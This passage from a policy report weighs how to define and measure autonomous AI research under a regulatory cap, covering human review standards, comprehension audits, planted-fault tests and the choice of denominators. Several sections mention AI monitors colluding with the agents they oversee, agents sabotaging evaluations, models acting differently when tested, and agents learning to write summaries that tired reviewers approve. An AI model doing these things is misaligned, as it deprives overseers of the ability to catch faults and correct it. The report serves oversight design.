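| A person edits one line without reading the rest | Counts | Probably counts | Counts, unless there were three rounds of instructions | Counts |
| One AI reviews another's work, and no person does | Counts | Counts | Depends on the number of instructions | Counts |
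| A person gives one instruction, then checks everything | Counts | Does not count | Counts | Does not count |

**A person sets the goal and never looks again.** Pistillo and colleagues consider the handover of research to AI complete only when humans no longer direct, execute, review or authorise any of it. If a cap used that standard, one sentence of direction from a manager would exempt months of otherwise unsupervised work. In Anthropic's April experiment on weak supervisors, people supplied little more than the problem and the scoring rubric. A rubric written in advance cannot show that an agent reached a high score by a method nobody would have accepted. For a cap, the experiment should count as reviewed only if someone examined what the agents did.

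**An agent starts other agents.** Suppose an engineer asks an agent to improve the filter that selects training data. The agent starts twenty others, each of which tests a different filter, and then recommends the best one in a two-page summary. The engineer reads the summary, checks the winning filter and approves it, but no person reviews the other nineteen tests, and a faulty one might have eliminated a better filter. Counting turns gives no stable answer, because the engineer may have exchanged ten messages with the first agent and none with the others. The result then depends on whether the company treats them as one piece of work or twenty-one.

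The simplest solution is to count each agent's work separately and treat it as unreviewed unless a person examined it. The job logs that Dean and Larsen propose would help.

Whether a person changed the work is the wrong test of whether research was autonomous. If any human edit made a task non-autonomous, a company could avoid the cap by having an employee change one variable name in every file, even though each edit would show only that someone saw that line. A person who reads a thousand lines and finds nothing to change has reviewed all of them, but the task would still count as autonomous under this test.

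**One AI reviews another.** A cap limits how much research goes ahead without a person's judgement, so research reviewed only by another AI still counts as autonomous. A company might reasonably want credit for AI review, since it can catch bugs that engineers miss. At Anthropic, an automated Claude reviewer reads proposed code changes before they can merge. The company estimates that the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai if it had read every change. But Pistillo and colleagues warn that AI monitors can share blind spots with the agents they oversee, or even collude with them. If the AI reviewer refers some changes to people, the company can count those as reviewed.

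### Wording for a rule

A workable definition needs one test for what the agent did and another for what people did afterwards. Epoch AI's level 4 suggests the first: the agent completed most of the task. This leaves out a scientist who accepts a few suggested lines of code. The second test is whether a person examined the work in time to stop it, because a review that comes after a flawed result has gone into a training run cannot keep it out. A rule might read:

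> A research task is autonomous if AI agents completed most of it and no person examined the work before the developer relied on it. A developer relies on work when it merges the work into its code, uses it to train a model or bases a further experiment or decision on it. Setting a goal, writing a scoring rubric or giving instructions does not count as examination, and neither does a review by an AI system. A person who examines a summary has not examined the work it summarises, and a person who edits part of the work has examined only the parts they read. If the developer cannot show that a person examined the work, the task is autonomous. If one agent starts others, the developer must count the work of each separately. These rules apply to all AI research, whether or not the task is on a published list.

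The rule still has to specify how thorough an examination must be and what unit to use when adding up the tasks. By Anthropic's own ratings, its autonomous share in August 2026 would have been between 0% and 26%, depending on how much of the Claude-led work its staff had examined in time.

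## Deciding what counts as human review

A company under a cap can lower its autonomous share by having people examine more of what its agents do, or by settling for a weaker kind of examination. For Anthropic in August 2026, the standard of examination decides where the share falls between 0% and 26%. Let q be the fraction of the Claude-led work that staff examined to the required standard. The autonomous share is then

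s = 26% × (1 − q)

To get under a 20% cap, staff would need to have properly examined at least 23% of the work Claude led (q ≥ 0.23). If a signature counts as proper examination, they met that threshold, because a person approves everything Claude leads. No published figure shows whether they would meet it under a stricter standard.

### Four standards

Suppose an agent rewrites the program that selects training data, and the new version silently discards every document above a certain length. An engineer has to review the change before the next training run. A rule could require any of four things.

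| Standard | What the engineer must do | What happens to the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded approval | Sign off on the change | It reaches the training run unless the engineer happens to look |
| Reading | Read the code before signing | The engineer may notice it or may skim past it |
| Explanation | Describe, without help from AI, what the program does and how it can fail | A question about long documents would expose it |
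| Fault-finding | Have a record of catching faults that someone planted on purpose | The engineer will probably catch it if it resembles the planted ones |

Recorded approval is the easiest standard to count and the easiest to fake. An engineer can sign without properly examining the change, and the log entry will look the same as one made after an hour of careful work. A standard that requires the engineer to read the change forbids this, but an inspector can usually confirm only that the file was open on someone's screen.

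Lin, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue for something close to the third standard, explanation. Their Cognitive Integrity Threshold is the minimum understanding a person needs to oversee AI. Someone above the threshold can test whether an output is right instead of merely plausible, reconstruct the reasoning behind it under time pressure, and recognise when the work should stop. Approval from someone below it is nominal, even if they read everything. For software, the threshold requires engineers to understand the assumptions, the design trade-offs and the ways the code can fail, but not to remember syntax.

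Lin and colleagues expect oversight to collapse abruptly once understanding falls below the threshold, because in routine work the AI makes up for what people no longer understand. They argue for this but don't measure where the threshold lies. A regulator who adopted the idea would still have to work out what a reviewer of, say, training data needs to know.

Being able to explain work is also different from being able to find its faults. The engineer might correctly explain that the program drops long documents but wrongly believe this is harmless.

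### How much people examine now

The lowest published figures for human review come from safety monitoring. Pistillo and colleagues calculate from OpenAI's disclosures that the company escalated for review between one in 100,000 and one in 10,000 of its internal coding trajectories, which are records of what an agent did on a task. At Anthropic, AI monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week on the company's most-used internal platform. Other AI systems filter and summarise these, and people read about 50, or one in 2,000 of those flagged. The monitors flag one or two transcripts in every thousand, so the total must be 50 to 100 million a week, of which people read at most one in a million.

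These figures mainly cover safety monitoring, so they do not mean that agents do 99.99% of the research unreviewed. Safety monitors look for agents that misbehave, for example by sabotaging an evaluation. In ordinary code review, an engineer asks whether a change is correct and worth keeping. Engineers could read every line their agents wrote even if no transcript was escalated, and a cap should count that work as reviewed. Pistillo and colleagues acknowledge this limit of the public data, but their summary describes the figure more broadly as the share of agent activity that people review.

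Monitoring would often come too late to count as review under a cap anyway. Anthropic's staff almost always read an escalated transcript within a week, but the code may already be in use by then. In one incident at OpenAI, the company's monitor raised a flag within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. A follow-up letter to Anthropic on the website of Rep. Casar's office notes that, by the company's own account, an incident in its evaluations in April 2026 went undetected for roughly three months. Anthropic began going through the transcripts two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure.

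Evidence about ordinary review inside the companies is mostly anecdotal. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) quotes the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam: "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". The paper also provides the best available data, which come from open-source AI projects. It studied 2,135 code repositories belonging to 224 organisations, comparing the first quarter of 2024, before coding agents were common, with the nine months to June 2026.

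In both periods, someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of the merged changes that showed no trace of AI. The review rate for changes with traces of AI was typically about eight percentage points lower, but this gap disappears when projects are weighted by their number of regular contributors instead of their number of changes. The rate was much lower for 42 accounts that submit changes in bulk, each merging at least 300 in some quarter. People reviewed about half of these accounts' changes in early 2024 and less than 30% by 2026. Among repositories active throughout the study, the rate fell less, to a median of 40%. Bodkin and colleagues selected these accounts by volume, so the accounts' changes are not necessarily the work of AI.

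A formal review in this dataset can be a single click, so the 80% measures recorded approval. Comments are slightly better evidence of whether anyone read the code. In early 2024, reviewers left about four comments per thousand lines. By June 2026, the rate had fallen to 46% of that level for changes without detected AI use and 36% for changes with it.

Reviewers may not be working any less. The median regular contributor submitted 2.8 times as much code in 2026 as in early 2024. By a rough calculation that combines figures for different groups of changes, reviewers now write about 1.3 times as many comments as before (2.8 × 0.46), spread over nearly three times as much code. Either way, the effect on a cap is much the same, because each change gets less attention while the recorded review rate hardly changes.

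### What happens to reviewers' skill and attention

A company could respond by requiring people to read more. How much that helps depends on how well they can still spot problems, and some evidence suggests that working with AI makes them worse at it. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports a randomised trial in which software developers learned an unfamiliar programming library, some with an AI assistant and some without. According to Anthropic's account of the trial, the 52 participants were mostly junior engineers. In a quiz straight afterwards, those who had used AI averaged 50% and the others 67%. The gap was widest on debugging, the skill a reviewer most needs. The AI users finished the coding task about two minutes sooner, but that difference could be due to chance.

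Scores seemed to depend on how people used the assistant. Four participants who left all the coding to it averaged 39%, while two who had it write the code and then questioned it until they understood the result averaged 86%. These groups are too small to prove much. The trial also tested people minutes after they had learned something new, so it does not show that experienced researchers lose skills they already have.

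People who must repeatedly authorise an agent's next step can also stop looking at what they authorise, which *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) calls "approval fatigue". The paper cites research in which experienced developers trusted an agent's plan to show what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. The worry goes back to 1983, when the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that the more an automated system can do, the less prepared its operators are for its failures.

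Mitchell and colleagues conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer" and add that the decline could reinforce itself. If developers count approvals as successes when training the next agents, those agents may learn to write confident, easily skimmed summaries that tired people accept, and the approval rate would then rise as the reviews got worse.

One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that a person has to authorise while the work is still under way. The difference is real, but much of their evidence comes from other settings, such as clinical alerts and essay writing. That evidence is a good reason to test reviewers at AI companies, but it doesn't show how far those reviewers' attention has declined.

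Better agents would not necessarily solve the problem. As Lin and colleagues argue, people learn from the failures they encounter, so a reviewer whose agent is almost always right gets little practice at noticing when it is wrong. There is also some evidence that people defer to agents on matters of judgement. Pistillo and colleagues cite a trial in which, 86% of the time, participants chose the option their AI agent had been secretly assigned to favour. Some would presumably have chosen it anyway, so the figure alone does not measure the agent's influence.

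### Comprehension audits

Bodkin and colleagues want companies to use comprehension audits to test whether people understand the research they are responsible for. Independent experts would question the people behind a piece of work, much as examiners question a doctoral student about a thesis. The auditors would normally come from outside the company but work inside it for months, with access to its code, documents and plans.

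**Selection.** The auditors choose a "contribution", such as a completed experiment, a new dataset or a change to the way the company trains its models. A contribution may consist of hundreds of code changes or agent runs. Whoever directed the work and accepted the results is accountable for all of it. Auditors pick some contributions because they look important or poorly reviewed, and others at random. They study the work before telling anyone they have chosen it, then call a meeting at short notice so the team has little time to cram.

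The auditors question the team in a meeting that lasts up to about 90 minutes. The team may use software, including AI, to find and display its work, but not to analyse it or produce answers. Members must explain what they built, why they designed it that way and how it fails, and must say if they learned something only after the work was finished. They must thoroughly understand the design, the code and the research process, and know the results well. The auditors do not expect them to explain why a neural network behaves as it does, since nobody in the industry can fully do that. Only one member needs to be able to answer each important question.

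An invented case in the paper shows why auditors need to ask follow-up questions. A team has built a system that runs experiments and automatically promotes the best model for other teams to use. Agents wrote about 70% of the code, and someone has reviewed every change. The team leader explains the design well and says that the system excludes any run that stops early. When the auditors ask to see where it does this, a colleague checks the code and finds that it fills in the missing scores with the median of the completed runs. An unfinished run could therefore beat finished ones on tests it never took. The team cannot say whether this has happened and fails the audit.

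A team can pass the audit, pass on condition that it repairs a gap, or fail. One critical gap is enough to fail a team, but mistakes of scientific judgement are not, provided the team understands what it did. In a second invented case, an engineer reruns a benchmark after a strange result, reports the better-looking second run and admits under questioning that there was no good reason to exclude the first. The engineer passes, with a recommendation to be more rigorous. Because the audit tests whether a team can explain its work, a team can pass with work that a good reviewer would have sent back.

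After a failure, the company must stop developing the contribution and pause any release that depends on it, including internal releases, until the auditors confirm that the team has closed the gap. The pause continues during an appeal. A unit that fails repeatedly loses its authority to release anything and must withdraw affected releases. Individuals face no disciplinary action, partly so that they have less reason to bluff.

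A regulator could connect the audits to a percentage cap by counting an agent-led contribution as unreviewed if it fails its audit, though Bodkin and colleagues do not connect the two. Auditing everything would take a company too much time. The pilot that Bodkin and colleagues propose would take about 1,000 hours of auditors' time for 22 contributions, or roughly 45 hours each, plus about 150 hours from the company's staff.

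The number 22 comes from a short calculation. Let f be the fraction of contributions that would fail an audit, and suppose the auditors choose n of them at random. Each has a probability of 1 − f of passing, so if the results are independent, the probability that all n pass is (1 − f)ⁿ. The probability of finding at least one failure is therefore

P = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

With a failure rate f of 10% and n = 22 audits, the probability of finding at least one failure is P = 1 − 0.9²² ≈ 0.90. With 21 audits, it would be about 0.89. The paper gives the numbers for other failure rates.

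| Contributions that would fail | Audits for a 50% chance of finding one | For a 90% chance | For a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |

A sample this small can show that some review is nominal, but it can measure how much only roughly. If 5% of contributions would fail an audit, 22 audits would find no failures about one time in three. If two of the 22 failed, the best estimate of the failure rate would be 9%, but the 95% confidence interval would run from about 1% to 29%. A company close to its cap could dispute any correction to its autonomous share based on such an estimate. Stopping the work that failed does not require an estimate of the overall rate.

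Nobody has yet run a comprehension audit. Bodkin and colleagues admit that a pilot without failures could mean either that the staff understand their work or that the audit cannot detect when they don't. The auditors might also be lenient with a company that pays them or can withdraw their access. The paper proposes that someone other than the company choose the auditors and that a review board oversee them.

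### Tests with planted faults

An inspector can test reviewers' fault-finding more directly by secretly planting known errors in agents' work and counting how many the reviewers miss during the normal review. If they catch 14 of 20, their miss rate is 30%. The inspector then removes any planted errors that remain before anyone relies on the work.

Other industries already test human reviewers with planted cases. Pistillo and colleagues note that the United States Transportation Security Administration projects images of fictitious weapons onto airport screeners' X-ray displays, and that clinical laboratories must process samples whose results the regulator knows but has not disclosed. Apollo Research, where they work, has planted failures in agents' records to test the automated reviewers of Anthropic and OpenAI. No one has published a comparable test of the companies' human reviewers. Anthropic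 wrote that it "did not run extensive evaluations" of its human review step, and OpenAI lists reliability standards for human reviewers as future work.

Pistillo and colleagues propose reporting the share of planted faults that get past both the AI monitors and the human reviewers. To enforce a cap, an inspector would also need a separate result for the reviewers, because with excellent monitors the combined figure could look good even if the reviewers caught nothing. A rule might exempt a team's reviewed work from the cap only while the team catches at least 80% of planted faults. That threshold is illustrative, because without published tests nobody knows what a good team would achieve.

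Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a reviewer who misses a fault should get a break, a change of duties or retraining. They also list warning signs that a company could find in its records without planting faults: reviewers spend less time but approve as much as before, disagree with agents less and less often, or stop asking for more information when the stakes rise. Each sign has an innocent explanation, such as better agents. Reviewers who know the company is timing them can also leave a file open while they do something else, and managers may be tempted to use the data in performance reviews.

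Planted-fault tests are harder to pass with a cursory review, but they have weaknesses. Reviewers who suspect a test pay more attention, so the results probably overstate how careful they usually are. Inspectors can also plant only the faults they think of, and reviewers may learn to spot those and no others. A subtle error in the design of an experiment is much harder to plant convincingly than a bug in a program, so questioning reviewers may be the better test for research decisions.

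### Whether AI review should count

If the purpose of review is to catch faults, AI may come to do it better than people. An AI reviewer can read every change and does not get bored. Anthropic already runs one on proposed code changes. A company could plant faults to test whether AI or human reviewers catch more ordinary bugs, and if the AI caught more, the company would have good reason to use it.

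The share of faults caught would depend heavily on how the company combined AI and human review. Suppose the AI reviewer catches 80% of faults and people catch 60%. If both review everything and their misses are independent, only 0.2 × 0.4 = 8% of faults get past both. If people see only what the AI flags and have the final say, the company catches 0.8 × 0.6 = 48%, fewer than either would catch alone. Safety monitoring at Anthropic resembles the second arrangement, because people read only what AI systems have selected. The 8% figure is optimistic, since subtle faults are likely to escape both.

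An AI reviewer that scores well at finding planted bugs might still fail to report sabotage by an agent much like itself. Models, like people, behave differently when they suspect they are being tested. Bodkin and colleagues therefore accept AI review as an addition to human understanding, but not as a substitute for it until developers can make a strong, evidence-based case that automated research is safe without that understanding.

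Their position is more convincing for model training than for routine code changes. People who no longer understand how the company trains its models are badly placed to stop a dangerous training run, even if the code has few bugs. But if a human reviewer catches less than the AI does in a routine change to a file converter, the human review mostly adds delay. A cap above zero lets the company treat the two cases differently. It could leave the file converter to its AI reviewer, count the change as autonomous, and save its people's attention for the training run.

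## Choosing what the percentage is a percentage of

A 20% cap can permit or forbid the same month of research, depending on what the regulator counts. Larkfield, an invented laboratory with about 200 research staff, completes 10,000 research tasks in one month, 4,000 of them without human review, so its autonomous share is 40% of tasks. Its staff log 32,000 hours and its agents log 160,000, of which 48,000 go into unreviewed work, so the autonomous share of labour hours is 48,000/192,000, or 25%. Agents allocate 8% of the laboratory's research computing power at their own discretion. Larkfield also makes 60 major decisions, such as whether to start a large training run, and an agent makes one of them (1.7%) without a person.

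Larkfield therefore exceeds a 20% cap if the share is measured by tasks or hours, but not if it is measured by computing power or decisions. All four figures are correct. They differ because agents do much of the small work at Larkfield, while people control most of the computing power and make nearly all the big decisions.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 metrics for tracking how far AI automates AI research and the effects of that automation. It does not propose a cap, but several of its metrics would supply the records a cap needs.

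### Tasks

The share of tasks is

s = unreviewed tasks / all tasks

A company can calculate the percentage from a sample of tasks, but it needs to know what each task was, who did it, and whether a person examined the result in time. *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that for the ratings behind its 26% figure, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its work records, Slack messages and other documents of July 2026. The company sorted the tasks into a tree of 542 categories, 378 of them at the finest level. Claude then investigated how people and AI had done the work, and a separate Claude grader assigned the automation levels.

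Sampling error is a minor problem at this scale. A random sample of only 1,000 tasks would be enough to estimate Larkfield's 40% to within about three percentage points. Misclassifying tasks could cause much larger errors, especially if a model does the classifying and misjudges how much AI models did unsupervised.

Counting tasks fits the way people usually review work, one code change or one experiment at a time. It also captures routine unreviewed work that uses little computing power and involves no major decision. But a corrected typo counts as much as a new way of rewarding a model during training. Tasks also have no standard size, so one team may log a week's work as a single task and another as fifty, and a company could pad the total on purpose.

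The count also changes as agents get cheaper. A commenter on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, calls the "fraction of work done by AIs" a relatively useless measure, because having AIs changes what work a company does. Suppose Larkfield's agents start running 5,000 small tests a month that its staff would never have run, and nobody reviews them. The share rises to 9,000/15,000, or 60%, although people review exactly as many tasks as before. This is a strong objection to using the fraction to measure how much research has sped up, which was the commenter's subject. It is a weaker objection to using it for a cap, because unreviewed work that agents add should count towards the cap even if no person used to do it.

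### Computing power

Here the share is

s = research computing power that agents allocate at their own discretion / all research computing power

The numerator comes from Pistillo and colleagues, who want companies to report how much computing power for experiments their agents can allocate without human approval. They consider this especially important because computing power limits what research can achieve. They cite an estimate that an AI company with all the world's most brilliant people but a hundredth of its current computing power would probably make less progress than it does today.

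A regulator has to distinguish the computing power used to run an agent from the computing power the agent controls. An agent that costs $50 to run might launch an experiment that costs $500,000. If the numerator included only the cost of running the agent, it would leave out the $500,000.

Most of the necessary records already exist. Chan and colleagues rate it moderately to highly feasible to report how a company distributes its computing power, since companies track it closely to control costs and reserve hardware months ahead for large training runs. Sorting the jobs into training, evaluation, experiments, internal use of agents and service to customers is harder. Chan and colleagues suggest that one automated classifier could label jobs when staff and agents submit them, and another could label the logs of agents and chatbots. A cap would also need a record of who approved each job,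 as would the job logs that Dean and Larsen propose.

Money might look like a simpler unit. Chan and colleagues' "capital share" is the cost of computing power as a percentage of all research spending:

capital share = (research computing costs / total research spending) × 100

The capital share, which is the share of a company's spending that goes to computing power, cannot serve as the autonomous share. A company that spends $90 million on computing power and $30 million on everything else has a capital share of 75%, whether people or agents launch the jobs. A rise might mean that machines are replacing staff, but it could equally mean that chips have become more expensive or that the company has started a bigger training run. The capital share is still useful background for a regulator, and accountants could calculate it from existing books.

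If the percentage is measured in computing power, work that uses little of it barely counts. An agent that rewrites the filter on a company's monitoring system, for example, may use almost none. IT之家 reports Anthropic's related caveat that safety research usually needs much less computing power than frontier training, so its share of the chips understates the effort that goes into it.

One large job can also dominate the total. A training run that people planned and approved might take up 60% of Larkfield's research computing power, while the agents use 8%. If the run's chips go to serving customers after it ends, the agents' share would rise to 8/40, or 20%, with no change in what the agents do.

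On the other hand, a percentage of computing power works well even as the number of agents grows. Ten times as many agents still have to compete for the same chips, so their share of research computing power rises only if the company lets them control more of it.

### Labour hours

In hours, the share is

s = unreviewed agent hours / (human hours + agent hours)

In mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 agent workdays for every human workday, according to the company's *Research acceleration* (2026). Before June, the ratio was below 1. By November it had reached 5.7, according to Pistillo and colleagues, who cite OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report (2026).

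OpenAI adds up how long its agents run and divides by eight hours. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* calculates that 3.1 agent workdays equal 24.8 agent hours for each eight-hour human day. At the same rate, 5.7 agent workdays equal 45.6 hours. Many agents run at once, and the total includes agents that other agents started. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reports that the heaviest 1% of users at the company regularly generated more than 60 agent hours a day by June.

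Agents accounted for about 76% of all logged hours in August (3.1/4.1) and 85% in November (5.7/6.7). Neither percentage measures the share of research done autonomously, because OpenAI does not say how many of the agents' hours went unreviewed. In the months before the September report, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

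An hour of agent time is a poor match for an hour of human time, because how long a program ran is a weak indication of how much it accomplished. If a faster chip let Larkfield's agents do the same work in half the time, they would log 80,000 hours, 24,000 of them unreviewed, and the autonomous share would fall from 25% to 21%. The total also depends on whether the log counts open sessions or only active work. Pistillo and colleagues quote Anthropic's finding that Claude sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for human input, so counting open sessions could give five times as many hours.

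Agents also work in numbers that no human team could match. To solve the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics, OpenAI ran about 10,000 agents for 88 hours. If all of them ran throughout, that is 880,000 agent hours, more than four times what all the people and agents at Larkfield log in a month. One unreviewed research project of that size would raise Larkfield's share from 25% to 87% if the share is measured in hours, but would add only one task to Larkfield's 10,000. Pistillo and colleagues conclude that any proportion between human and AI work is likely to be inflated from now on.

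Human hours, meanwhile, almost vanish from the total. Let r be the number of agent hours per human hour and u the fraction of agent hours that nobody reviews. Then

s = u × r / (1 + r)

At Larkfield, r is 5 and u is 30%, so the share is 25%. As r grows, the second factor approaches 1 and the share approaches u. If Larkfield dismissed half its researchers and its agents carried on as before, the share would rise only to 27%.

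The same formula gives the amount of unreviewed work a fixed cap allows. At OpenAI's August ratio, a 20% cap allows 0.82 unreviewed agent workdays per human workday (0.2 × 4.1). At the November ratio, it allows 1.34, over 60% more, provided people also review nearly twice as much agent work as in August.

A regulator could instead count the hours a skilled person would have needed to do the same work. OpenAI already uses estimates of this kind to group tasks by difficulty. Counting these hours would remove the effect of faster chips, but someone has to estimate them, and the estimates are hard to check for research that no human team would attempt.

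Spending on agents is no steadier. In *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, Emberson values the researchers' usage at the prices outside customers pay. An OpenAI chart, reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison, shows the median researcher's daily agent usage rising from almost nothing in February to about $150 worth in June and roughly $600 worth by late August. A denominator that includes such spending would change greatly every few months.

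The records of human work are more useful. Chan and colleagues propose software that classifies what is on researchers' screens and reports how much of their time goes into writing code, designing experiments, directing agents and reviewing what agents produce. It would miss thinking done away from the computer, and staff might reasonably object on privacy grounds. But it could expose approval given without real review. Larkfield reports 112,000 agent hours as reviewed. If its staff spent 8,000 of their 32,000 hours on review, each of those hours would have to cover 14 hours of agent work, and an inspector would want to know how they managed that.

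Headcount is easier to obtain because personnel departments already record it. Chan and colleagues would break it down by team and seniority. A drop in headcount could mean fewer people are available to review work, but headcount may stay high until late in the automation process, because people become more valuable as long as some step still depends on them.

### Decisions

The last of the four is

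s = major decisions that agents make without a person / all major decisions

The word "major" is essential because if opening a file or choosing a search term counted as a decision, people would make almost none of a company's decisions. IT之家 reports that Anthropic analysed more than a billion agent decisions from August 2026 alone.

Pistillo and colleagues split decision-making into direction-setting and authorisation. Direction-setting means choosing which research questions to investigate and which experiments to run. Authorisation means approving a step whose consequences would be severe or hard to reverse if it were a mistake. They want companies to publish a list of the decisions they reserve for people, and suggest what a standard list might include:

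- approving a costly training run or scaling up an experiment
- deploying a model, inside the company or outside it
- weakening the oversight of agents
- building further development on a particular version of a model
- approving, delaying or pausing work because of a risk assessment
- retiring or replacing a model

Anthropic is considering human approval for "certain decisions" as agents take on more research, but according to Pistillo and colleagues it has not said which ones.

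For authorisation, a reserved list works better than a percentage because it sets a cap of zero on the decisions it names. A 20% cap would let agents make 12 of Larkfield's 60 major decisions, and all 12 could concern the monitoring of agents. The one decision that an agent did make might be harmless or alarming, depending on which it was. A percentage suits direction-setting better, because a laboratory chooses among experiments all the time, most bad choices only waste resources, and people can usually reverse them.

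Chan and colleagues offer two ways to collect the data. One is to survey the people responsible whenever they sign off on a major decision, asking what oversight they exercised and whether AI drafted the options, supplied the analysis or made a recommendation that people adopted with little change. This would catch cases in which an agent effectively made the decision and a person only signed off. But the answers are subjective, and researchers may understate how much they relied on AI. Chan and colleagues rate the survey's feasibility as low to moderate, partly because each company must first define which decisions count as high-stakes.

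The other is a permission list, which records what agents may do without approval, such as changing production code or starting a training run. Companies have to settle these permissions anyway, so writing them down is comparatively easy. But the list gives only the formal rules. Staff may grant exceptions freely or approve requests within seconds.

OpenAI says its people still set research priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy systems. The company also sorted its agents' output by type of research work and found that high-level planning made up a minimal fraction. That fraction is weak evidence about the agents' influence, because OpenAI measured it in tokens, the small chunks of text that models produce, and choosing a research direction takes far fewer tokens than writing the code for it.

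The number of major decisions probably changes least as agents multiply, since a laboratory with ten times as many agents does not necessarily launch ten times as many big training runs. But the share of major decisions made by agents may stay near zero while agents take over all the lower-level work.

### Weighting by importance

A regulator could keep tasks as the unit and give the important ones more weight. If wᵢ is the weight of task i, and uᵢ is 1 when nobody reviewed it and 0 otherwise, the weighted share is

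s = Σ wᵢuᵢ / Σ wᵢ

Suppose 1,000 of Larkfield's 10,000 tasks are consequential, meaning that they affect training, safety tests or the monitoring of agents, and that 100 of these are among the 4,000 unreviewed tasks. If a routine task has a weight of 1 and a consequential task has a weight of 10, the unreviewed share is 4,900/19,000, or 26%. If a consequential task has a weight of 100, the share is 13,900/109,000, or 13%. Larkfield complies if the regulator sets the weight of a consequential task at 21 or more, and there is no obvious way to show that 21 is too high or too low.

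The more heavily consequential tasks are weighted, the closer the result comes to 10%, the unreviewed share of those tasks. A regulator who cares mainly about them can count them separately and avoid the argument over weights. Someone must still decide in advance which kinds of task are consequential. If the company could decide afterwards, it would be tempted to classify whatever it had failed to review as routine.

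### The accounting period

A long accounting period allows bursts of unreviewed work. If Larkfield completed the same number of tasks every month, it could leave 10% of them unreviewed in each of ten months and 70% in each of the other two, and still average 20% over the year. Those two months might be when it trained its next model.

When agent use grows quickly, annual totals also give too much weight to the last months of the year. If agent hours doubled every month, as the value of OpenAI's agent usage recently has, the last month would account for about half of the year's agent hours. A company could not tell until that month whether it would comply.

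If the measurement period is very short, one event can change the result. Anthropic's published figures on computing power cover a single week, 13 to 20 July, which is enough for a snapshot but would be a poor basis for penalties if a large training run started or stopped that week. Decisions should be measured over the longest period because there are so few of them. If a small company makes four major decisions in a month and an agent makes one of them, the agent's share is 25%.

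For tasks and computing power, a reasonable compromise would be to require monthly reports and limit the average of the last three months, perhaps with a higher limit for any single month. Work that spans two months should count in the month when the company first relies on it, because a review after that would come too late.

### Company, project or type of task

A company-wide percentage is the simplest to audit, but it averages across projects and can hide a closed research loop. Calculating the percentage for each project would reveal more, although companies can redraw the boundaries between projects, and a small project may complete too few tasks for its percentage to be meaningful.

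A cap that covered only the most advanced project would push work to other projects. OpenAI saw something similar in August, when it restricted research on its Astra model for security reasons. In the following week, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models in one kind of training fell by 59%. Allocation to other models rose enough to offset about 85% of that decline, so the total hardly changed.

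A good reason to count by type of task is that agents are much better at some types than at others. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports OpenAI's figures for November. Agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference.

With one company-wide cap, a laboratory could sensibly use its whole allowance on the routine checks and have people review all the inference code. It could also use the allowance on inference code and have people review the checks. A uniform 20% cap on each type of work would prevent this second allocation, but would force people to review most of the routine checks. Different limits for different types would solve both problems, but would require more rules and lead to more disputes about which type a task belongs to.

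The types also have to be broad. If Anthropic's 15,000 sampled tasks were spread evenly over its 378 narrowest categories, each category would have about 40 tasks. A measured share of 20% in one category could then be off by 12 percentage points in either direction. If the same sample were spread evenly over Epoch AI's six main categories, each would have 2,500 tasks, and the margin of error would be below two points.

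### Combining measures

| Denominator | Larkfield's share | Main records | What it captures | What it misses | As agents multiply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 40% | Sampled task logs and review records | How widely unreviewed work has spread | The size and importance of each task | Rises if agents add small unreviewed tasks |
| Labour hours | 25% | Agent running times, staff time records | How much agent activity goes unreviewed | What an hour achieves; the loss of human staff | Human hours nearly vanish from the total |
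| Computing power | 8% | Job logs showing who chose each job and who approved it | Control over the resource that limits research | Cheap but important work | Fairly stable, because chips are limited |
| Major decisions | 1.7% | Sign-off surveys, permission lists, decision logs | Who controls the main choices | Everything below the top level | Hardly moves, even if agents do all the other work |

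The denominators miss different things, which is the main reason to use several. Chan and colleagues likewise argue that none of their metrics tracks automation perfectly, but one can make up for another's weakness. For example, a growing role for AI in high-stakes decisions would be more worrying if defects in AI-generated work were also increasing. Anthropic already reports separate measurements for AI's share of the research, the oversight of agents and the allocation of computing power.

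A regulator should set separate limits and require companies to meet all of them, rather than combine the results into one number. The plain average of Larkfield's four shares is 18.7%, so the laboratory would meet a 20% cap on that average while leaving 40% of its tasks unreviewed. The rule might reserve the most serious decisions for people, limit the computing power that agents can allocate, and cap the unreviewed share of each broad type of task. It is better to have companies report labour hours than to set a legal limit on them, because they depend so much on the speed of the machines.

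Setting several limits requires more records and gives companies more ways to break the rule by accident. All the limits could also miss the most important change. Chan and colleagues point out that automating the last human bottleneck, such as setting the overall direction, could speed up progress dramatically while barely changing the metrics. If direction-setting made up three of Larkfield's 60 major decisions, handing it to agents would raise the share of decisions from 1.7% to 6.7% and leave the other three shares almost unchanged. A reserved list that includes direction-setting would prevent this, but a percentage probably would not.

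## Setting the level and changing it over time

Larkfield leaves 4,000 of its 10,000 monthly tasks unreviewed, so capping unreviewed tasks at 40% of the total would change nothing there. A 20% cap would force it to review more tasks or do fewer. The size of either change would depend on how many tasks its people can review.

### How review limits output

If R is the research that people do themselves or review in a month (H in the earlier formula), the cap limits autonomous work to R × c/(1 − c). Adding R gives a limit on T, all the research:

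T ≤ R / (1 − c)

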